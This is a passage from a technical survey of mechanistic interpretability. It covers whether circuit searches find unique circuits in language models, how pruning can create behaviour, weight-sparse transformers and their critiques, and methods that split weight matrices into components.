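The 4.1% edge overlap is about twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits' nodes overlap much more, by 64% on the names and 49–93% across the nine benchmarks, so the circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways.

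The number of alternative circuits also depends on how much of the behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When a circuit only had to do the names task, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4%. When it had to match the whole model's probabilities for every next token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### The edges they all share

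Twenty searches with the penalty, each avoiding the earlier circuits, found circuits for the names task that together contained 7,382 different edges. Only 11 edges were in all twenty circuits, but those 11 are enough to choose the right name over 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core, but the overlap of twenty sets is bound to be small. If each circuit had been a random 3% of the edges, practically no edge would have been in all twenty.

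Three of the 11 form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. This path alone gets 86.7% of the sentences right. Without it, the circuits' average accuracy falls to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. New searches that exclude the path find no circuit above 80%.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that no edge is indispensable. Deleting any one of the three from the whole model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but deleting any two lowers it to about 31%. The effects are therefore far from additive, and testing edges one at a time would miss their importance.

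They also argue that the search does find accurate circuits without these edges if it handles the two sentence patterns separately. But within each pattern the right answer is always in the same position, the first name in one and the second in the other, so a circuit for a single pattern could succeed by using the order of the names, without detecting which name occurs twice. The case against a shared core is therefore weaker than the case against a unique circuit.

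Chen and colleagues argue that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour because the effects of edges on the model's scores add up. If four edges raise the right name's lead by 4, 1, 3 and 2, the first two together have the same effect as the last two. In their proof, they assume that effects are approximately linear and argue that if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must have nearly the same effect.

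This argument works for very few prompts. By the proof's count, a model of GPT-2 small's size has 12 × 13 = 156 removable parts, and so fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. But just 47 output numbers, each sorted into one of ten bins, have 10⁴⁷ possible outcomes, so every circuit could give a different one. Two circuits that match each other also need not match the whole model, so the proof needs a separate assumption that they do. The experiments are much better evidence for rival circuits than the theorem is.

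### Three sources of variation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why searches return different circuits, each of which calls for a different test.

1. *An unstable search.* Small differences in the data or the random seed change which edges a method keeps. Repeating the search under the same conditions measures this, and keeping only the edges that recur in most runs reduces it.
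2. *Several minimal subgraphs with one function.* Different selections of edges do the same job. Researchers can test this by running each circuit on the data used to find the others.
3. *Real redundancy in the model.* The whole model contains separate routes, each able to do the task. To show this, someone has to delete the routes from the whole model, separately and together. If they are redundant, the model should survive losing either one but not both.

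Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in their main experiment. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to supply the target. The words came from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a mixed control. The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

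The search was very unstable. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for one condition appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits did equally well on data from another run of the same condition, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band (0.366 against 0.385 in the largest model).

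The edges that were unique to one band weren't specialised for it either. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on the band itself. They conclude that their results support the view that the search is unstable and that several subgraphs are equivalent, but do not establish real redundancy.

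The names circuits don't show that the model has independent routes either. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges were still in place. If B were an independent route, the model should have kept choosing the right name. B may need the 96 edges it shares with A, or it may work only when the mask also removes edges that interfere with it.

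### Circuits that a search creates

An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how removing interference can create a circuit. Six units receive two binary inputs, and the network's output is the XOR (written ⊕) of all six:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the output is $x_2$. The unit $v_1$ alone is a faithful circuit. So is the pair $v_2, v_4$, because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, and so is the pair $v_3, v_5$. These three circuits share no units, and each needs all of its units. But in the whole network, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, so if you delete $v_1$, the output is always 0. The pairs produce $x_2$ only after the mask has removed the units that cancel them.

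Hadad and colleagues use this network to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". The set $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is minimal in the sense that it stops working if any one unit is removed, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a working circuit. A search that removes parts one at a time guarantees at most this weak kind of minimality, so it may stop at different circuits depending on the order of removal. Even a stronger guarantee would not ensure a unique circuit, as the two pairs show. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues had earlier listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions and found many that made no errors.

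Choosing which weights to keep can make even an untrained network perform a task. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports masks that let networks with random weights correctly classify 80% of handwritten digits and 24% of small photographs, where guessing would score 10%. These masks used information from training a copy of the network.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) trained a network by choosing which of its random weights to keep, without changing their values. They gave every weight a score, kept the top-scoring percentage in each layer, and adjusted only the scores during training. A subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a larger, trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark.

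They attribute this to the huge number of subnetworks. If each one works with probability $q$, and we treat them as independent, the chance that none of $S$ subnetworks works is $(1-q)^S$. A network with fifty weights has about 10¹⁵ subnetworks. Even if only one in 10¹⁴ works, the chance that none does is about 1 in 80,000.

A successful mask therefore shows that a network can be pruned to perform a task, which is weaker than showing how the network performs it. One control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as Cao and colleagues did for probes. Later work on transformers with mostly zero weights uses a nonsense task to test for the same problem, and work on splitting weight matrices chooses its ablations adversarially.

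### Backup components

Some attention heads compensate when others are deleted, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do for the main name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar self-repair during factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. This is puzzling because nobody ablates layers in ordinary use, so the spare capacity seems wasted.

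Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. On average, the repair restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

They identify two contributing mechanisms, neither of which requires a spare copy of the head. First, the final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if deleting a head shrinks the stream from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution becomes 25% larger. Second, small sets of MLP neurons normally cancel part of the head's effect, and they cancel less once the head is gone.

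Chen and colleagues say their rival circuits differ from backups because they are already active when the model runs normally, but their main test does not establish this. Isolating a circuit switches off more than 96% of the edges, which disturbs the model far more than deleting a head does, so the remaining parts may behave differently than they do in the whole model.

### Confident and unsure answers

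*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies groups of 12 MLP neurons, small enough that all 4,096 subsets of a group can be tested. The model is given two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where it has to get from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba", and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

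In three models with about 1 to 1.7 billion weights, replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, though replacing one to eight of them was enough. In 17 of those 28 cases, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common changed the answer.

Such alternatives were much more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the right answer's logit exceeded the other answer's. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases when this lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 when it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers are exploratory.

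The same pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any three neurons can then overturn a lead of 2.5, so the 12 can be split into four non-overlapping sets that each do it. A lead of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of twelve share at least two. The measured effects were roughly additive, so the number of alternatives partly reflects how close the answer was to changing. The experiments also tested which neurons can change an answer, not which could produce it with the rest of the model removed.

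Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the type of ablation matters. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing.

These activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so zeroing them mostly removes a constant, as with the neuron whose activation averaged 10. Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question.

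The choice of replacement values also affects how unique a circuit appears. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on the names task, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. The resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges they used in total when the replacement values came from other prompts, and 302 of 6,951 when the values were zeros.

### One mechanism at a coarser level

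Circuits with different connections might still carry out the same steps. In the XOR network, the pairs $v_2, v_4$ and $v_3, v_5$ perform the same calculation with duplicate parts, so it is reasonable to call them one mechanism. The unit $v_1$ computes the same answer in a different way. Comparing outputs cannot show whether two circuits use the same mechanism or different ones.

The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from the copying task. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The attention heads common to all conditions included most of a known copying mechanism, in which one head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this record to find the earlier sequence and copy what followed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues transferred internal states between sequences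 from different frequency bands, the model gave the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

They checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when both were present. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on a cue. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed two mechanisms, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that worked about equally well across frequency bands.

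Changing the frequency of the words doesn't change the task, so a shared mechanism is likely from the start. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can have low faithfulness on each other's variants, which suggests that a single task label may cover several mechanisms. Shared components don't necessarily show that the mechanism is shared either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the same head in the names circuit carries different signals for different sentence patterns.

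A coarser description can also make circuits for different tasks look alike. When Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, those for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, higher than the 0.23 between two methods' circuits for the same task. Coarse evaluation can also hide missing connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all conditions and restored every outgoing edge of the components involved, accuracy rose from 12–62% to 51–99%, depending on the model.

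There is therefore good evidence that one mechanism copies words of different frequencies. A single mechanism is also plausible for the names task, because the circuits share a path and many components, but Chen and colleagues compared the circuits' edges and accuracy, not the information that passes along the edges.

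## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Searches in ordinary language models can return many different circuits for one task, partly because the models have so many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. They reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many places. If so, training itself could produce the sparse dependence and unit alignment that researchers otherwise have to assume.

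### Zeroing weights at every step

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. Each training step has two stages:

1. Update every weight in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed fraction of the weights, largest first, and set the rest to zero.

The fraction of nonzero weights is the same for every matrix. It starts at 100% and usually falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can return if one update takes it further from zero than the smallest surviving weight. A weight's size is an unreliable guide to its importance in a finished network, but here training continues after every cut, so the remaining weights can adjust to make up for those removed.

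The researchers also zeroed three-quarters of the activations at many points in the model. They kept one part dense, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. Because the table covers common token pairs, the sparse weights don't have to store them.

### One circuit for each task

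Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For example, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, or which use of a variable suits the variable's type.

A node in their circuits is one neuron, one channel (a single coordinate) inside an attention head, or one channel of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

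To find a circuit, the researchers freeze the model and learn a mask over its nodes, much as Cao and colleagues did for subnetwork probes. Each node has a trainable number $\tau$ and is on if $\tau$ is positive. The method computes gradients as if each switch were a smooth function of $\tau$, whereas Cao and colleagues made the switches random. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The same mask is used for all prompts and tokens, and every deleted node is fixed at its average over the training text. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, because these are often badly calibrated, but say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

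They compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

Each circuit the search finds is sufficient for its task, because it must do the task with everything else held at its average. To test whether the circuits are also necessary, Gao and colleagues held each circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the nodes matter to the whole model, although this doesn't show that they do the same job there as in the pruned model.

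### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because each neuron then has fewer connections and the nonzero weights can go in more positions. Training on more text improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

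The researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of a chip's units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but do not expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones.

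### Closing a string

The simplest circuit the researchers worked through by hand has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, matching the one that opened it.

The circuit depends on how an attention head chooses where to look. The head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token so far. The larger the product of query and key, the more the head attends to that token. It then adds up the tokens' values, weighted by attention, and writes the result to the current token's stream. The circuit works as follows:

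1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP layer writes to two channels. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key. Its query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second channel as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

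Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Attention is proportional to $e^{\text{query}\times\text{key}}$, which is $e^6\approx403$ for the opening mark and $e^0=1$ for each other token, so the opening mark gets $403/423\approx95\%$ of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95.

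Gao and colleagues checked part of this account in the whole model. On all kinds of code, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats. A constant therefore reproduces most of the query's effect, even outside the task.

The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think that, with so few connections to follow, someone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

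### A bracket counter that loses count

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The circuit counts brackets in three stages:

1. The vector for the token `[` sets off a channel that detects open brackets.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero attends equally to every token so far. Its output is therefore the *average* of the bracket detector, which serves as a measure of depth.
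3. A second head uses this depth as its query. Below a threshold, nearly all of its attention goes to a built-in "sink" that contributes nothing. Above the threshold, it attends to real tokens and raises the score of `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly chooses `]]`. In 20 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.1, and it wrongly chooses `]`. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens also gives 0.1, and here `]` is correct. But if an earlier comment adds an unmatched bracket, two brackets in 12 tokens give 0.17, and the model wrongly chooses `]]`.

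Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both errors and then produced them. The whole, unpruned model made mistakes on long nested lists, and the probability of the right answer fell along with the activation of the depth channel. This is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning, because the predictions were about inputs that had played no part in the search. However, dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may count in the same way, or long lists may be hard for any small model, so the match with the depth channel is more informative than the error alone.

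The diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out add another 1,217. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate, though they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task, and they say the same of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. That circuit copies the variable's name to the place where the variable receives its value, and later uses the name to look that value up.

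### Bridges to a dense model

Developers will not replace their models with ones that need hundreds of times as much compute to run, so Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model as a readable copy of a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

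Training penalises inaccurate translation between the two models' intermediate results. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The sparse model must therefore work with the dense model's intermediate results as well as match its final answers.

To test the copy, the researchers edited the dense model through it. They chose a node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and recorded its activation $a$ on a string with each type. They then changed the dense model's activations by

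$$\Delta h = s\,(a_{\text{single}}-a_{\text{double}})\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node and $s$ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. Given a string that opened with a double mark, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single one. A second edit made the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", though with a weaker effect.

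Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The edits show that the directions found with the bridge influence the dense model's output. The dense model may still compute them with a different circuit from the sparse model's, because training compares the two models only between layers.

### Good scores on a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Another was a simplified version of the names task, and a third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

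The original finding mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori had several reasons to doubt that they described what the models were doing.

The clearest test used a nonsensical task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the stories would teach a model this pattern, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The pruning had evidently created the behaviour, much as a mask can make a random network classify photographs.

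The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so circuit size gives some information about what a model has learned. But a count of 30 nodes means little without measuring how many nodes a nonsense task would need.

Pruning can also change how parts of a model work. In the whole model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values that survived pruning were large only on names. Anyone who studied this circuit would miss how the whole model uses attention to pick out the name.

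Individual nodes also changed roles. One activated positively for male names in the whole model and negatively for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. A necessity test would not reveal such changes, because a node can be important in both models but do something different in each.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Drori's version of the names task has sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two different rules give the right answer:

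| Sentence | Right answer | Rule 1: gender of the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo went to the shop, Mia urged … | him | him | him |
| Leo went to the shop, Alex urged … | him | him | her |

The whole model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they used the second rule. Others generalised like the whole model.

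The seeds changed only the starting mask and the order of the examples. Rival circuits in ordinary models agreed on the task being studied, and these circuits likewise agree on every example used in the search. They differ on new sentences, and only comparing them with the whole model shows which circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues used long lists for this kind of test.

### Two ways to flatter a small circuit

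The normalisation layers that contribute to self-repair can also make a small circuit look better than it is, because they amplify whatever remains when the residual stream shrinks. For example, if ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer and the stream has a size of 10, their combined contribution after normalisation is 10/10 = 1. If we delete eight of them, along with enough else to shrink the stream to 2, the two remaining nodes contribute 2/2 = 1, as much as all ten did before. If the layer had still divided by 10, they would have contributed only 0.2.

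To stop this, Drori froze the scales, so that every normalisation layer in the pruned model divided by the same number as in the whole model. This made the circuits much larger at a given loss. They generalised better to sentences with matching genders in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so freezing the scales does not fully solve the problem. Rescaling the final scores, as Gao and colleagues do after pruning, could make a small circuit look better than it is in much the same way.

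The size of a circuit also depends on the value that replaces a deleted node. Gao and colleagues fix the node at its average value, whereas Drori set it to zero for most of the experiments because this usually gave much smaller circuits. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Another researcher, commenting on Drori's post, reported generally finding that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros.

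Both results are possible because an average leaves a constant behind. Setting that constant to zero makes the task harder if the surviving nodes rely on it, so the circuit has to grow, but easier if the constant interferes with them. Zeroing may also shrink the stream further, in which case the normalisation layers would amplify it more. Drori concluded in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, and that researchers should not simply look for the smallest circuit with a good score.

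Gao and colleagues also considered replacing deleted nodes with their activations on a paired prompt, and found that this made good scores much easier to get. In one task, the two prompts in a pair share a variable name. Activations that carry the name are then the same in both, so the search can delete the steps that copy it without affecting the result. Replacing deleted nodes with their average activations over all the training text exposes this omission. A stricter test would replace each deleted node with its values from arbitrary pieces of text, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass it. Another option is to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unselected nodes, as later work on splitting weight matrices does.

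### What the critique leaves standing

Drori criticises the pruning method and says that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The tests also used zeros where Gao and colleagues used averages, which may have made the failures more common. The failures do not undermine the bracket counter's successful predictions. The difference in circuit size most needs a new test, because nobody has yet shown that it holds under a more faithful pruning method.

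A network with fewer weights has fewer edges everywhere, so its circuits can have fewer edges without being simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in vision transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights pruned after ordinary training. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for the nodes that reproduce the model's decision about whether a photograph shows it. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but they included 15.6–15.9% of the model's nodes, compared with 15.0% in the dense model.

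Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most cases, so having fewer edges cannot fully explain the smaller circuits in models trained to be sparse. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while later pruning only removes weights from a computation that has already formed. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which Zhang did not do.

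Zhang also guarded against the problems that Drori had found by training each mask to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and by stopping the normalisation layers from amplifying what remained after masking. Without the second precaution, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than those of the 90% pruned models, which would have made pruning seem to simplify the model.

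Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored only those in one object's circuit. This reversed 93% of the total drop in the model's confidence in the right answers, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. A learned mask can therefore find parts that the whole model depends on, if the search prevents the obvious shortcuts.

Getting sparse connections takes less compute when starting from a trained dense model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices and treats each coordinate between them as a unit. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from other methods, including transcoders, to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. Unlike pruning, this method creates new units, which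 may explain why it gave smaller circuits and Zhang's pruning did not.

### Describing one weight at a time

If sparse training makes single weights meaningful, someone should be able to say when a given weight matters without first choosing a task or pruning a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for nonzero weights in MLP layers:

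1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token of a text.
2. Show a language model the places where it changed most, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask for 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true where the weight should matter.
4. Score every candidate and keep the best.

To score a description $f$, they measure the model's loss four times. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. For $L_f$ the weight is active only where the description applies, and for $L_{\neg f}$ only where it does not. Then

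$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},$$

and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, and keeping it only elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.0008. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. One that picked out a random half would score about 0.5.

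Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, and to two dense models, Pythia-70m and another from Drori. They tested each description on the text it was based on, on new text, and on ten further samples. A description passed the last test only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
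|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a share of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is a little below the table's figures for new text and above those for the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories, and their rates on the strictest test differ by a factor of more than six.

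This evidence doesn't depend on a search for circuits, so Drori's objections to pruning don't apply to it. Part of the gap between the sparse and dense models may still arise because it is hard to describe when a weight matters if deleting it changes almost nothing. Among weights in the sparse models whose deletion changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter had a reliable description. The dense models have very few weights with so large an effect.

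Some descriptions are very simple. One weight in the code model has practically all of its effect at the words "import" and "from". Other descriptions show that a neuron does several jobs. A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Six of its 20 most influential input weights respond to such verbs, but three others respond to verbs like "thought" and "believed" and lower the neuron's activation.

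For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the score depended heavily on how much text the function could examine. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound, since short functions like these cannot express what a passage means or keep track of a long one. Even a perfect score would establish only when a weight matters, and someone would still have to work out what it computes.

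## Splitting weight matrices into components

Unlike sparse training, parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and learns new units from its weights. It does not assume unit alignment, so a learned unit need not match a weight, a neuron or an attention head. It still assumes a form of sparse dependence, in which a small share of the units should be enough to produce the network's output on any one input.

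### Rank-one pieces

Here is one way to split a 2×2 weight matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the change a ROME edit adds to a matrix. The row sets which combination of the inputs the piece reads, and the column sets how much of that combination it writes to each output. The first piece reads $x_1+x_2$ and writes twice that sum to both outputs. The second reads $x_1-x_2$, adds that difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

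The second piece outputs zero on the input (3, 3), and the first outputs zero on (1, −1), so each can be deleted there without changing the result. One piece is therefore enough for any multiple of either input. But all four weights matter on both inputs. For example, setting the top-right weight to zero changes the output from (12, 12) to (9, 12) on the first input and from (2, −2) to (3, −2) on the second.

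The same matrix also splits into its two columns. This split would be better if only one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nonzero at a time, because each input would then need only one column, whereas it would need both of the pieces above. So the best split depends on the data as well as the matrix. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns, so features in superposition, such as five features stored in two dimensions, can each have their own piece.

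### From gradients to worst cases

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They wanted the components to add up to the network's weights, each component to be as simple as possible, and only a few to be needed for any one input. They suggest that the knowledge that the sky is blue, for example, might involve neurons scattered over several layers but still correspond to a single direction in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that direction should then affect the network's output only when the network uses that fact.

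Each component had as many parameters as the whole network, so it could span several layers. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, added up the $k$ highest-scoring components, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the expected structure, with small errors, in three artificial networks, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

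The method was impractical for larger networks. A thousand components need a thousand times as much memory as the network itself. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, and only a narrow range of settings worked. Gradients also predict the effect of deleting a component as unreliably as they predict the effect of deleting a single weight.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems. They replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take far less memory. They trained small networks to predict how much of each piece can be removed on each input, instead of using gradients and a fixed $k$, and tested the predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, the pieces had the right directions and about 99% of the right length, compared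 with about 90% for the earlier method.

The two methods split the 50-neuron network's output matrix differently. The earlier one found about 100 components, roughly one per function. The newer one found 50 that are nearly all active on any input, so they amount to a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen $k$. If they are right, the wrong setting produced a structure that looked plausible.

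Random removals rarely include the most harmful combination of pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues used random removals to train decompositions of language models, they found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. Their May 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for such combinations during training.

A related method, from *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), splits gradients instead of weights. It measures the distance between the network's outputs on two examples and computes the gradient of that distance with respect to all the weights. It then looks for a set of simple directions in weight space, a few of which can approximately reconstruct each gradient. On the network with five features in two dimensions, this gave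 one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. These directions don't have to add up to the network's weights, and they describe small changes, so moving along one of them does not always switch a computation off.

### Causal importance and masks

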